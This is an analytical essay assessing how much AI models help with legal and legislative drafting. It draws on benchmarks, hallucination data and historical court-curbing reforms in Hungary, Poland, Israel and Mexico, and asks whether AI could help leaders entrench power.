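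Multiplication explains most of the gap. If each of 56 criteria had an independent 89.01% chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be:

0.8901⁵⁶ ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15%

The actual pass rate is about 65 times higher. Shorter rubrics can't explain the gap, since the same calculation would give 6.9% even if every task had only 23 criteria. Some drafts must therefore miss many criteria while others miss none.

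Harvey's rubrics probably cause some of this clustering. In the takeover example, each hidden issue has between four and nine criteria, so a model that overlooks one issue fails several criteria at once. At the opposite extreme, if each task had nine issues, and a model had an 89% chance of meeting all of an issue's criteria and otherwise met none, it would pass about 35% of tasks. Opus 4.8's result falls between the two extremes. On the tasks it failed, it missed about 12% of the criteria on average, or roughly seven out of 56.

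### Results for later models

Later models have done much better. Several organisations now run their own versions of LAB. Each row below gives the best all-pass rate on one version, except the row for Anthropic's test of its own model.

| Publisher and date | Model | Criteria met | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 9.6% |
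| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| Mercor, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | not given | 17.8% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8%, after a penalty for hallucinations |

The rows are not directly comparable because the publishers use different tasks, tools and judges. But models have also improved within a single leaderboard. On Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, Opus 4.7 scored 8.7% and Opus 5 scored 17.8%. On a task with 56 criteria, the current leader in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) misses about two, while Opus 4.8 missed about six in Anthropic's test.

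The exact rankings deserve little weight. Vals AI uses 120 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for a score of 27% runs from about 19% to 35%, and the top several models are statistically tied. Grading errors also matter a lot under the all-pass rule. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria, a flawless draft graded on 56 criteria would pass only 57% of the time. Some tasks were impossible to pass at first, and Harvey has since removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set.

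On this kind of work, an office that Claude refused could switch to a model it controls and lose little or nothing in measured quality. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), GLM 5.2, the model that Hugging Face ran on its own machines, tied with Opus 4.8 at 7.5%, for about 15% of the cost. In November, Vals AI scored GLM 5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, at 14.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.2%.

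Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) found in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that all-pass rates were 1.5 percentage points higher on average when a model checked its draft and then changed it, a sizeable difference given that the best model scored 7.1%. This is only a correlation, since models may revise more on tasks they can already do. But a practised user who tells the model to check and revise its draft could well get better work than one who accepts the first version.

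### What one mistake costs

The all-pass rule suits legislation better than it suits much private work. Two companies that find a mistake in their contract can agree to fix it, but opponents of a new law have a reason to look for mistakes and sue over them. A court that finds one clause unconstitutional may be able to strike out that clause alone, but if the other clauses depend on it, the court can strike down the whole law. Opponents can also challenge problems that the rubric omits, so a draft that passes every criterion may still be vulnerable.

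However, a mistake does less harm to a government that can easily legislate again. A leader with a loyal majority and an urgency procedure might fix a bad clause within days, and a captured court might overlook it. The all-pass rate matters more to a leader who is about to lose their majority or still faces independent judges.

A draft that fails can also save a lot of work if a lawyer corrects it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer needs 20 hours to write a legal analysis from scratch. If checking a model's draft takes six hours and correcting it takes four, the lawyer saves ten hours. But if the lawyer has to repeat most of the research to find the mistakes, checking might take 15 hours, which would save only one hour overall.

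The kind of mistake therefore matters a lot. A lawyer can check a wrong date against its source in seconds, as students did with the quotations in the court-file trial. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the draft points to them. For example, a legal drafter might find a missed conflict with an existing statute only by searching the statutes again.

The cost of running the model is almost negligible. The leading model on the Vals AI test took about 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task, and that money would have bought one or two minutes of work from the private lawyers Wisconsin's Republican leaders hired. Almost all of the remaining expense is paying for the time of the person who checks the draft.

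### Comparisons with practising lawyers

Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish scores for models only, so it is hard to say whether a 27% all-pass rate is better or worse than a lawyer's. Junior lawyers' first drafts also have mistakes, which is why partners review them. A model at 27% would be a serious substitute for human lawyers if they passed only 20% of these tasks, but far behind them if they passed 80%. Having a few experienced lawyers attempt a sample of the tasks under the same rules would be one of the cheapest ways to improve the evidence.

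In a different study, Vals AI compared AI tools with lawyers. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the study covered seven legal tasks and used independent lawyers supplied by Cognia Law, a legal services provider, as the baseline. Vals AI concluded that AI delivers some value in legal work, but comparing AI with people does not measure uplift.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations. Anthropic reports results from a version that Artificial Analysis runs. It has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation, and ranks models by comparing their answers with one another. Opus 4.8's rating implies that it would beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about two of every three comparisons. But the rating covers work from every occupation, including spreadsheets and slides, and doesn't measure how either model compares with a lawyer.

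### Invented citations and other errors

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false information as fact. In legal work, they may invent a court case or a quotation from a real one, or misstate what a court decided. A model's speed helps much less when the user has to check every citation.

The trial with Vincent AI and o1-preview gives the clearest comparison between people with and without AI. Schwarcz and colleagues found that Vincent, which retrieves real legal sources, did not introduce more hallucinations. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), o1-preview deepened the legal analysis but did introduce more hallucinations. AI World's productivity figures differ somewhat from those in the published abstract, so its summary deserves some caution. Access to sources probably prevented false statements, which better reasoning alone did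 not do.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* checks current models' work against the documents they received. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of the fifteen models listed, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9% overall. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met slightly fewer criteria but averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task and had the highest overall score, 20.8%.

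A rubric that only checks for the right content can therefore give high marks to work that contains serious falsehoods. This would be a particular danger in a trial of court-reform bills, where a draft might cover every required topic while relying on a power that the constitution doesn't give the legislature.

Neither this check nor the rest of LAB measures how often current models invent case law, because the models receive all the documents they need, and Vals AI runs its version with internet access disabled. A model that accurately reports what is in a folder might still invent a foreign judgment when asked to find a precedent. Midwest Frontier AI, which trains lawyers to use AI, lists several lawyers whom courts or regulators punished for misusing it. One, in Iowa in 2025, used AI in place of a paid legal database. A federal prosecutor with a 30-year career resigned in 2026 after reportedly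 using AI to catch up on a filing. These cases show that experienced lawyers don't always check AI's output, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which AI caused no problem.

An invented citation would hurt an aggrandizer more in court, where opposing lawyers would look it up, than in a speech or interview. There, a false foreign precedent, or a vague one like Poland's unnamed country, may go unchallenged. A model that often gets citations wrong could therefore be a liability in litigation but still be useful for public justification.

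### What carries over to public law

The trials resemble some of an aggrandizer's tasks more than others. Setting out a rule from several unfamiliar sources is much like comparing court laws from several countries. Writing a persuasive letter is similar to defending a bill in public, and analysing a complaint is the first step in answering a lawsuit. A small office can reasonably expect a real benefit from AI on these tasks, probably larger than the trials found, because current models are better than those the students used.

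The resemblance is weaker for research that has no clear limits. In the Minnesota trial, the five sources came with the assignment, and in LAB every relevant document is somewhere in the folder. A team reorganising a country's courts has to work out for itself which statutes, procedural rules and past judgments matter. It can miss a source without ever knowing that the source existed. (The drafting of statutes has its own difficulties, which need separate tests.)

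Most of the tested questions also have accepted answers. A debt claim is either within the time limit or too late, and a rubric can list the clauses that a takeover would trigger. Constitutional disputes often have no accepted answer. Experts may disagree about whether a new retirement age for judges is lawful, and the answer may change when new judges are appointed. A grader with a fixed rubric could mark down a sound argument for reaching the less popular conclusion, or reward a conventional argument that the country's judges would reject. Test designers can reduce this problem by grading whether a draft identifies the strongest objections, whichever side it takes.

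Nearly all of this evidence comes from private practice in the United States. The court-file trial wasn't set in private practice, but it too used American law in English. LAB's practice areas include takeovers, real estate and family trusts, for which lawyers have written huge numbers of similar documents. Laws that reorganise a constitutional court are much rarer, so a model has fewer examples to learn from and may do worse.

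AI may help less with legal drafting in some languages than in English. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 answered 92.9% of questions correctly in English on a general multiple-choice test, compared with 86.7% in Somali and 82.9% in Igbo. It warns that such tests may not capture real-world fluency or grammar. A bill must use precise legal terms consistently across clauses, so the gap in drafting could be larger than these scores suggest. If so, AI would help less in some of the poorly staffed governments that would otherwise have the most to gain.

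## AI in the drafting of statutes and regulations

Statutes are harder to draft than contracts or briefs in ways that tests of ordinary legal work barely measure. The text has to withstand opponents who look for mistakes to sue over, and it has to fit existing law. Each cross-reference must point to the right place in a statute that may have been amended several times, and transitional rules must settle what happens to existing licences, contracts or court cases when the new law takes effect.

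According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026), AI-written bills sent to the US House's drafting lawyers sometimes treat "state" as meaning only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from federal programmes. Other drafts cite earlier statutes wrongly. Wade Ballou, who led the drafting office until 2024, said AI can't determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The problem lies partly in incomplete instructions, because a politician has to make that choice. A good human drafter would ask which was intended, but if a model fills the gap instead, the bill contains a policy decision that no politician made.

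Opponents exploit drafting errors. Sanders and Schneier point out that a mistake in four words of the Affordable Care Act put health cover for more than 7 million Americans at risk in 2015. The Supreme Court excused the error, so a flawed text can survive if judges read it generously.

### From policy to enacted text

Governments and legislators have already used AI at each of the main steps:

1. **Consultation.** Officials collect evidence and public comments. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes a British tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses about water reform into themes in around two hours, at a claimed cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.
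2. **Research.** Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, used language models to compare how other states protect the data they hold. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that this led her to introduce a bill based on California's law. Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff.
3. **Drafting.** Kazakhstan's parliament used its own AI platform, with a legal model built on more than 800,000 legal acts, to draft a bill on children's online safety. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that it contains over 120 amendments, and that deputies revised the proposals with outside lawyers and experts.
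4. **Checking.** The US House has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change current law. If it can't work out where a change belongs, it returns an error, where a general chatbot might guess.
5. **Explanation.** New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain each clause.
6. **Amendment.** The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible attempts to delay a bill by filing huge numbers of them.

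Legislators also use AI to prepare for challenges from opponents. In January 2026, a group of conservative House Republicans published a budget plan prepared with a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the tool generates text that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what may go into a budget bill that needs only a simple majority. A summary of the plan said the tool would help "preempt Democrat challenges", though that does not show how well the text withstands them. Using AI this way is ordinary budget politics, but of all these uses it comes closest to the procedural strategy an aggrandizer needs.

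The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of US state legislative staff had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. These figures cover any use at work, so the share who draft bills with AI is presumably smaller.

### Announced savings and measured ones

Most published figures for time or money saved are targets or projections. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter claimed Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He had it generate a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the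 regulation itself seemed to be missing.

Another employee said the presenter also dismissed most of a rule's preamble as "word salad". But agencies explain their reasons in the preamble, and US law requires federal rules to rest on reasoned decisions. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency doesn't follow the required procedures. Zerzan set a lower standard, telling colleagues, "We want good enough."

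Even a careful before-and-after study of the department would be hard to interpret, because the department had lost more than 100 attorneys since the start of Donald Trump's second term. Any change in how well or how quickly it wrote rules could be due to those departures, AI, or both.

The United Arab Emirates announced a broader programme in April 2025, in which AI would suggest legal updates. Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* reports that officials projected it would speed up legislation by up to 70%. The system was still in development in January 2026, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The government had already updated 90% of its federal legislation by then, so those updates can't be counted as a result of the unfinished system.

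The projection is also hard to believe if it applies to the whole legislative process. If drafting takes a fifth of the time, doing it instantly saves only a fifth. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, a later article by Sanders and Schneier, argues that drafting is rarely the bottleneck, because people still have to bargain and agree, even in a monarchy. The Emirati government seems to have made speed a lower priority. Its January white paper put legal coherence ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* reports that the government wrote the paper with an AI company and the consultancy PwC, so it was still paying professionals for help with policy documents.

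Most of the regulatory streamlining that Virginia has reported came before its AI programme. Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025, using software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies. By then Virginia had streamlined 26.8% of its regulatory requirements, for a claimed saving of over $1.2 billion a year, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). An adviser to Vulcan told Reason that the state had gone through its code line by line before the AI pilot. At the end of Youngkin's term, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management claimed 35% and over $1.4 billion. If the two reports counted the same thing, about 8 percentage points and $0.2 billion a year came after the AI review began, and some of that was probably manual work. An official told Fox News that the agencies calculated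 their own savings.

Ohio has used AI to revise its administrative code since 2020, and its former lieutenant governor credits the effort with removing 2.2 million words. That work involved finding redundant text to delete, which is a different skill from writing new law that works.

The British consultation tool comes closest to a measured result, because its figures are for a completed task. But that task was sorting comments rather than drafting, and checking the AI's work took about eleven times as long as the work itself.

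### Complaints from the House's drafting office

In *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, Stan (2026) relays Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials familiar with the House Office of Legislative Counsel. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves. This is worse than the pessimistic example in the previous section, where correcting a flawed draft still saved one hour.

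The office's lawyers were already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three for every one that members introduced. Gizmodo reports that requests were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier, but this figure doesn't separate AI drafts from other requests. The lawyers are also less experienced than before, which could slow the work regardless of AI. Drafters probably remember the worst AI bills best, so interviews can't replace a record of hours spent.

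If the complaint is accurate, AI saves work for the member's office that sends the draft but makes more work for the drafting office that has to repair it. A study that measured only the member's office would find a large saving. An aggrandizer who runs the whole process would also have to do the repairs, unless the bill skips expert review. Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about bills skipping that review when lobbyists hand AI-written text directly to a committee, though she knew of no case.

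The bills came mostly from general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff have only three chat tools and no authorised agents (AI systems that carry out a task by themselves). An agent with access to the full statute book might make fewer citation errors, so the complaints are weak evidence of how much the best AI a government could get would help.

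### A test on Romanian bills

The most detailed recent test of legislative work concerns how governments justify bills. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models descriptions of the legal changes in 15 Romanian legislative proposals on labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure. They asked each model for the most likely explanatory memorandum for each proposal five times, which produced 450 texts. A model judge scored each text from 1 to 5 against the official memorandum.

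| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Factual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually found the right kinds of argument but was weaker on details. Its errors included invented article numbers, wrong dates and false references to institutions. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because staff are less likely to check a text that looks professional.

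The models did best on proposals that implemented European Union directives or changed procedures, with an average closeness score of 4.53. They did worst on unusual political proposals, with an average of 3.93. One such proposal reserved funds for a particular religious institution. Court reforms could fall into either group, depending on how closely they follow a familiar template.

The scores are imprecise. The judge never gave less than 3. Haiku's average of 4.64, with a standard deviation of 0.48, would result if 64% of its texts scored 5 and the rest scored 4, so in practice the scale had only two points for the best models. The judge may also have rewarded length, since longer texts scored higher and the top three models wrote roughly two to three times as much as the others. All three weaker models came from Meta, so the gap doesn't show that every open-weight model is worse. GLM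 5.2, for example, matched a leading commercial model on one version of the Legal Agent Benchmark.

Using the official memorandum as the answer key is a problem for research on entrenchment because the memorandum gives the reasons that a bill's sponsors chose to publish. A model that reproduced a misleading justification would get a high score for accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models write plausible public justifications than of how well they understand legislation. The models' performance at writing justifications is fairly impressive, since small, cheap models came close to the official arguments in Romanian. But Lucau and Voicu did not test people on the same task, and they took the memoranda from public websites, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

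Fewer studies test the legal text itself. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) calls models impressive on private-law documents but limited in drafting law, though it bases its example on a gun statute that GPT-4 wrote in February 2024. By contrast, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that drafting may be what models do best in policymaking. The two views are compatible because *CRAFT* refers to fluent first drafts and rewriting for different audiences, which demand less exactness than a statute's operative clauses. No published trial appears to compare bills that people drafted with and without AI.

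### Will AI make laws more complex?

Sanders and Schneier expect AI to change what laws contain more than how fast they pass. They argue that legislators who distrust the executive want detailed statutes that leave officials little discretion, and they cite a study that found significant US laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad room to fill in vague statutes. Congress now has more reason to write the details itself, but its committee staff is about 40% smaller than in 1980, according to Noveck's (2025) testimony to a House committee.

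AI could supply the missing labour. A model can quickly write about subjects as different as crop machinery and street lighting, and can work with thousands of pages at once, so a legislature could write separate rules for hundreds of special cases. When Congress and the president are opponents, the extra detail limits the president. But the later article warns that AI would also let powerful people dictate the outcome in every special case. They could hide what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. A leader who controls both the government and the legislature has no rival branch to restrain, so the power to dictate outcomes and hide loopholes would matter more than the power to limit the executive.

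Critics doubt that models can draft laws well. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that models learn from existing laws, so even if they save time, their drafts may conform too closely to past practice. Cary Coglianese, also a law professor, said models can't supply the policy judgement that makes a law effective. The House drafters also complained that models make mistakes. Conformity is a smaller obstacle to entrenchment than to original policy, because leaders trying to entrench themselves often copy measures from other countries.

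Errors are a more serious problem because more complex bills create more chances for them. A bill with 20 provisions has 190 pairs that could conflict, and a bill with 100 has 4,950. If each provision had an independent 1% chance of containing a serious mistake (an invented figure), the chance of at least one mistake would be 18% for the shorter bill and 63% for the longer one. Sanders and Schneier reply that AI can also check text, for example by noticing that a long insurance bill repeats a list of disasters but omits one of them in one place. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether checking improves as fast as drafts get longer.

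Researchers could settle much of this disagreement with legislative records, by following state legislatures as their staff adopt AI and comparing them with similar legislatures that adopt it later. If Sanders and Schneier are right, bills should become longer and more specific without needing more corrections per page. If the critics are right, more of the text should closely match existing laws, and legislatures should have to pass more amendments to fix mistakes. Coglianese suggests a quicker test of error-checking, in which trained people and models look for mistakes in the same draft bills. Planting known mistakes in the drafts would make the scoring easier.

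### What official use shows about aggrandizers

These cases show that governments use AI for drafting and that it produces text quickly. None has a comparison group, so they can't measure uplift. They also don't measure how well AI-written laws survive in court, a serious omission because misquoted provisions and flawed definitions invite lawsuits, as NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals* notes. A fair measure would compare how AI-assisted laws and similar laws drafted by people alone fare in the same courts.

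Kazakhstan's parliament has its own legal model, so refusals by commercial models would affect it less. But the children's bill does not show how well that model would draft a law to reorganise a court.

The cases provide little evidence so far that AI lets leaders manage with fewer people. British experts checked the consultation results, Kazakhstan's deputies brought in outside lawyers, and the Transportation Department expected its staff to proofread the rules Gemini drafted. Leaks also remain possible, since six of the department's employees spoke to ProPublica about the plan.

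## Laws that weaken courts, and the strategy behind them

A court-curbing law reduces a court's independence, membership, jurisdiction or power to review government actions. These laws suit a test of AI better than most entrenchment measures because opponents often challenge them and judges rule publicly on whether they stand. But a ruling depends on the judges as well as the text, so it is an imperfect measure of how well the law was written.

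### What court-curbing laws change

In *How Courts Die*, Sobreira divides attacks on top courts into those that change who sits on the court and those that change what the court can do. He notes that the political scientists Haggard and Tiede instead divide them into attacks on a court's powers, its members and its funding. A test of AI help needs a more detailed list of attacks, because a bill about judges' retirement raises different legal questions from a bill about jurisdiction.

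| What the law changes | How this can weaken the court | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | New judges outvote the existing ones | Franklin Roosevelt's failed 1937 plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court from nine justices to fifteen |
| Retirement | Early departures create vacancies | Hungary's cut in judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 |
| Appointment | The government gains control over who becomes a judge | Turkey's 2010 amendments, which let the president name 14 members of the Constitutional Court |
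| Jurisdiction | Judges can no longer review certain decisions | Israel's 2023 ban on reviewing whether ministers' decisions are reasonable |
| Voting rules | The court can't assemble enough judges or votes to act | Poland's higher quorum for its Constitutional Tribunal, which the tribunal struck down |
| Discipline | Judges fear punishment or dismissal | Turkey's 2010 changes to the board that disciplines judges |
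| Budget | The court can't do its work properly | Defunding, which Haggard and Tiede treat as a separate type |

Whether a law raises or lowers judges' retirement age is a poor guide to its purpose. Hungary lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges, but it abolished the retirement age for Constitutional Court judges once most of them were loyal to Orbán. Sobreira calls the second tactic "court-hoarding", which means wrongfully extending the terms of loyal judges. In 2015, Brazil's Congress raised the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 75. It wanted to deny President Dilma Rousseff more appointments, because her party would otherwise have chosen 10 of the 11 judges. Sobreira does not count this as court-hoarding, because the judges who stayed on were not loyal to Congress. An AI model that flagged only bills that lower a retirement age would miss two of these three changes.

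Scholars also disagree about whether enlarging a court is always wrong. Sobreira thinks it is, but he cites three others who argue that it can serve democracy. Expert graders would probably split the same way, so a test should ask them what a law would do to the court and treat the law's legitimacy as a separate question.

### What it means for a law to survive

A law is constitutionally resilient if it survives review by the national and international courts that can rule on it. The term describes what happened to the law, so a bad law can be resilient. A government can make a law resilient by writing a text that independent judges find hard to fault, or by controlling the judges. Only the first method depends on legal drafting, so a model that drafts well could plausibly provide uplift only there. Two laws from the European Union, one from Israel and one from Mexico show how hard it is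 to separate the two methods.

Hungary required judges to retire at 62 from January 2012. The change affected about 200 judges, or 10% of the country's total, according to EUbusiness' *EU court blasts Hungary over forced retirement of judges*. The government said it wanted a uniform retirement age for public servants and more openings for young lawyers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), the court accepted that both aims could be legitimate but found that the law served neither. Hungary was about to raise the general retirement age from 62 to 65 over eight years, while lowering the judges' retirement age by eight years almost at once. The law would also replace eight age groups of judges in 2012 and only one in 2013, so young lawyers would soon have fewer openings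 than before.

The EU court ruled against Hungary because the law discriminated by age and was disproportionate, without deciding whether it threatened judicial independence. Hungary's own Constitutional Court had already annulled the provisions in July, retroactively to 1 January, as the Hungarian Government's *EU court rules Hungary retirement law for judges discriminatory* points out. According to Scheppele, the government took control of that court over three years, and Orbán had been in power for only two at the time.

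The law failed in both courts, but judges who had turned 62 before 2012 had to leave by 30 June, before either court ruled. The EU court took five months even under an expedited procedure. A researcher who recorded only the rulings would count this law as a complete failure, although it had removed judges from their posts.

In April 2018 a new Polish law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges to 65. Those who wanted to stay longer needed the president's permission. The president did not have to follow any criteria or give reasons, and nobody could appeal. Poland, like Hungary, said it was bringing judges into line with other workers.

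This time the EU court decided the case on judicial independence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges* (2019) gives the reasons for the court's "serious doubts" about the law's real aims. The law affected almost a third of the Supreme Court's judges, including its president, whose six-year term the constitution guaranteed. Poland's president had unchecked discretion over who stayed. The court also cited the law's own explanatory memorandum as evidence against it. Language models came close to official memoranda in the Romanian test, but a fluent memorandum would not have changed how many Polish judges had to leave.

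The law had mostly lost its effect before the final judgment in June 2019. Poland amended it in November 2018, and in December the EU court ordered the government to suspend the retirement rules and let the judges continue in their posts. Kosc (2019), in *Poland’s Supreme Court reform breaches EU law, the bloc’s top court rules*, reports that Poland dropped the contested changes that month. Neither the Hungarian nor the Polish government could pack the EU court in Luxembourg, though both could pressure their own courts.

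**Israel.** Israel has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution. In July 2023 its parliament, the Knesset, amended one of them to bar all courts from reviewing whether decisions by the cabinet, the prime minister or other ministers are reasonable, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The amendment was short and clear, so careless drafting was not the problem.

The main legal question was whether the Supreme Court could strike down part of a Basic Law. Versa's *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset* (2024) reports that 12 of the 15 justices said it could, in extreme cases. Several of them cited how easily the Knesset can amend Basic Laws, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Eight of the 15 voted to void this amendment, so one different vote would have saved it. The panel also included a justice who had already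 retired. The outcome therefore depended on which judges heard the case, and possibly on when they ruled.

In September 2024, Mexico amended its constitution so that voters would elect federal judges, including Supreme Court justices. When opponents challenged the amendment in November, 7 of the 11 justices supported striking down parts of it, but the challenge failed because it needed 8 votes.

The Mexican amendment survived with 64% of the justices against it, a larger share than the 53% who struck down the Israeli one. If Israel had required the same share of votes as Mexico, opponents would have needed 11 of the 15 justices, and the amendment would have stood. The voting rule mattered more than the quality of the text, and no drafter of either amendment could have offset it with better wording.

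Three of these four laws lost in court, but this does not show how often court-curbing laws fail, because scholars discuss these cases for being important and contested. The cases are more useful for showing what a forecaster has to know. In the two European cases, the legal argument strongly influenced the outcome because the government could not control the judges. In Israel and Mexico, the number and views of the judges decided the outcome.

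### The Frankenstate

The EU court examined one measure at a time. In a short article, *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Scheppele argues that the danger often lies in how measures combine. A Frankenstate is a government built from rules that each work acceptably in some democracy but together remove the checks on power.

Scheppele's clearest example concerns elections. Germany lets the population of its electoral districts vary by up to 25%, more than the 10% recommended by the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law. This does limited harm in Germany because half of the seats in parliament come from party lists and are allocated to restore proportionality. Hungary's new districts varied by the same 25%, but Scheppele writes in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* that Hungary combined this with an Italian method of giving extra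 list seats to the winner, which made its system one of the most disproportionate in Europe. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote. She estimates in *Hungary and the End of Politics*, published in The Nation, that the opposition would have needed at least 6% more votes than Fidesz to win a bare majority.

Hungary's constitutional drafters had studied comparative law, so whenever critics objected to a rule, the government could name a respectable country that had it. The Venice Commission criticised how the government had adopted the constitution but made only gentle suggestions about most of its content.

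A simple calculation shows why reviewers can miss the danger when they check provisions separately. Suppose three bodies can each stop an abusive law, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them stops it is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Suppose three bodies each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a law, so the chance that at least one stops it is 87.5%. Removing any one body lowers this to 75%, a loss of 12.5 percentage points. A reviewer who considered three such reforms separately would expect a total loss of 37.5 points, but passing all three leaves nobody to stop the law, a loss of 87.5 points. These figures are invented and real checks are not independent, but the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses whenever one check can make up for the failure of another. The order of the reforms can also mislead. The first lowers the chance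 by 12.5 points, the second by 25 and the third by 50, so the last looks by far the worst even if all three are equally harmful.

One fair objection to Scheppele's idea is that every country has a unique combination of rules, so showing that no other democracy has the same one isn't enough. A critic of a country's rules also has to show that the combination leaves too few working checks. Scheppele does this in her election example by giving the size of the advantage the opposition had to overcome. This is harder to do for courts, because nobody can count the rulings judges would have made under the old rules.

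Scheppele also argues that governments avoid criticism by keeping to constitutional forms. Poland's government broke with those forms when it refused to publish rulings of the Constitutional Tribunal and then claimed that they had no legal effect. The European Commission reacted much faster to Poland than it had to Hungary. This fits her argument, but Poland's changes came five years later, and the Commission may have reacted faster because it had learned from Hungary.

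A rubric for testing AI that scores provisions separately will reward the wrong thing. A model could find a foreign precedent for every clause of a court reform and earn full marks while missing that the reform leaves nobody able to annul a law. A better rubric would cover the whole package, as Petrov's test does, and check who could still block an abusive statute afterwards, who appoints those people, and how many of them would have to agree. It could also cover what limits the harm of a borrowed rule in its home country, as party lists do in Germany.

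### Choosing a procedure and an order

Some parts of strategy can be graded because they have answers that a researcher can check. The choice of parliamentary procedure is the easiest to check because the rules are written down. Besides urgency procedures and huge bills on many subjects, Rogers describes governments that attached controversial measures to confidence votes or mislabelled them as money bills, which get less scrutiny. Others changed who sat on committees or relied on a partisan speaker to keep opponents from debating.

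Researchers could give participants a country's parliamentary rulebook and the text of a past bill. They would ask which procedures the government could have used, what scrutiny each would have skipped, and what objections each would have provoked. Specialists in that parliament could mark most of the answers as right or wrong.

The harder part is weighing speed against the risks it creates. The European Parliament complained about the "exceptionally short time frame" of Hungary's changes. Rogers recommends that courts be able to treat serious procedural defects as violations of the constitution. Where judges already have that power, a rushed law is easier to challenge in court. Turkey's government took longer in 2010. It put 30 provisions to a single referendum vote, combining changes to the courts with new rights for women, children and workers. It won 58% of the vote, and the EU welcomed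 the new rights and did not comment on the rest.

The order of the steps also seems to matter. Orbán's government first changed the membership of the Constitutional Court and only then extended its judges' terms. Extending the terms first would have protected judges chosen by his opponents. In Israel, the reasonableness amendment was part of a wider plan by Justice Minister Yariv Levin. According to Lawfare, this ruling and a second one in January 2024 effectively ended the plan. The amendment had also provoked mass protests, and some military reservists had stopped volunteering for service. A legal adviser who studied only the text and the case law would have missed this reaction.

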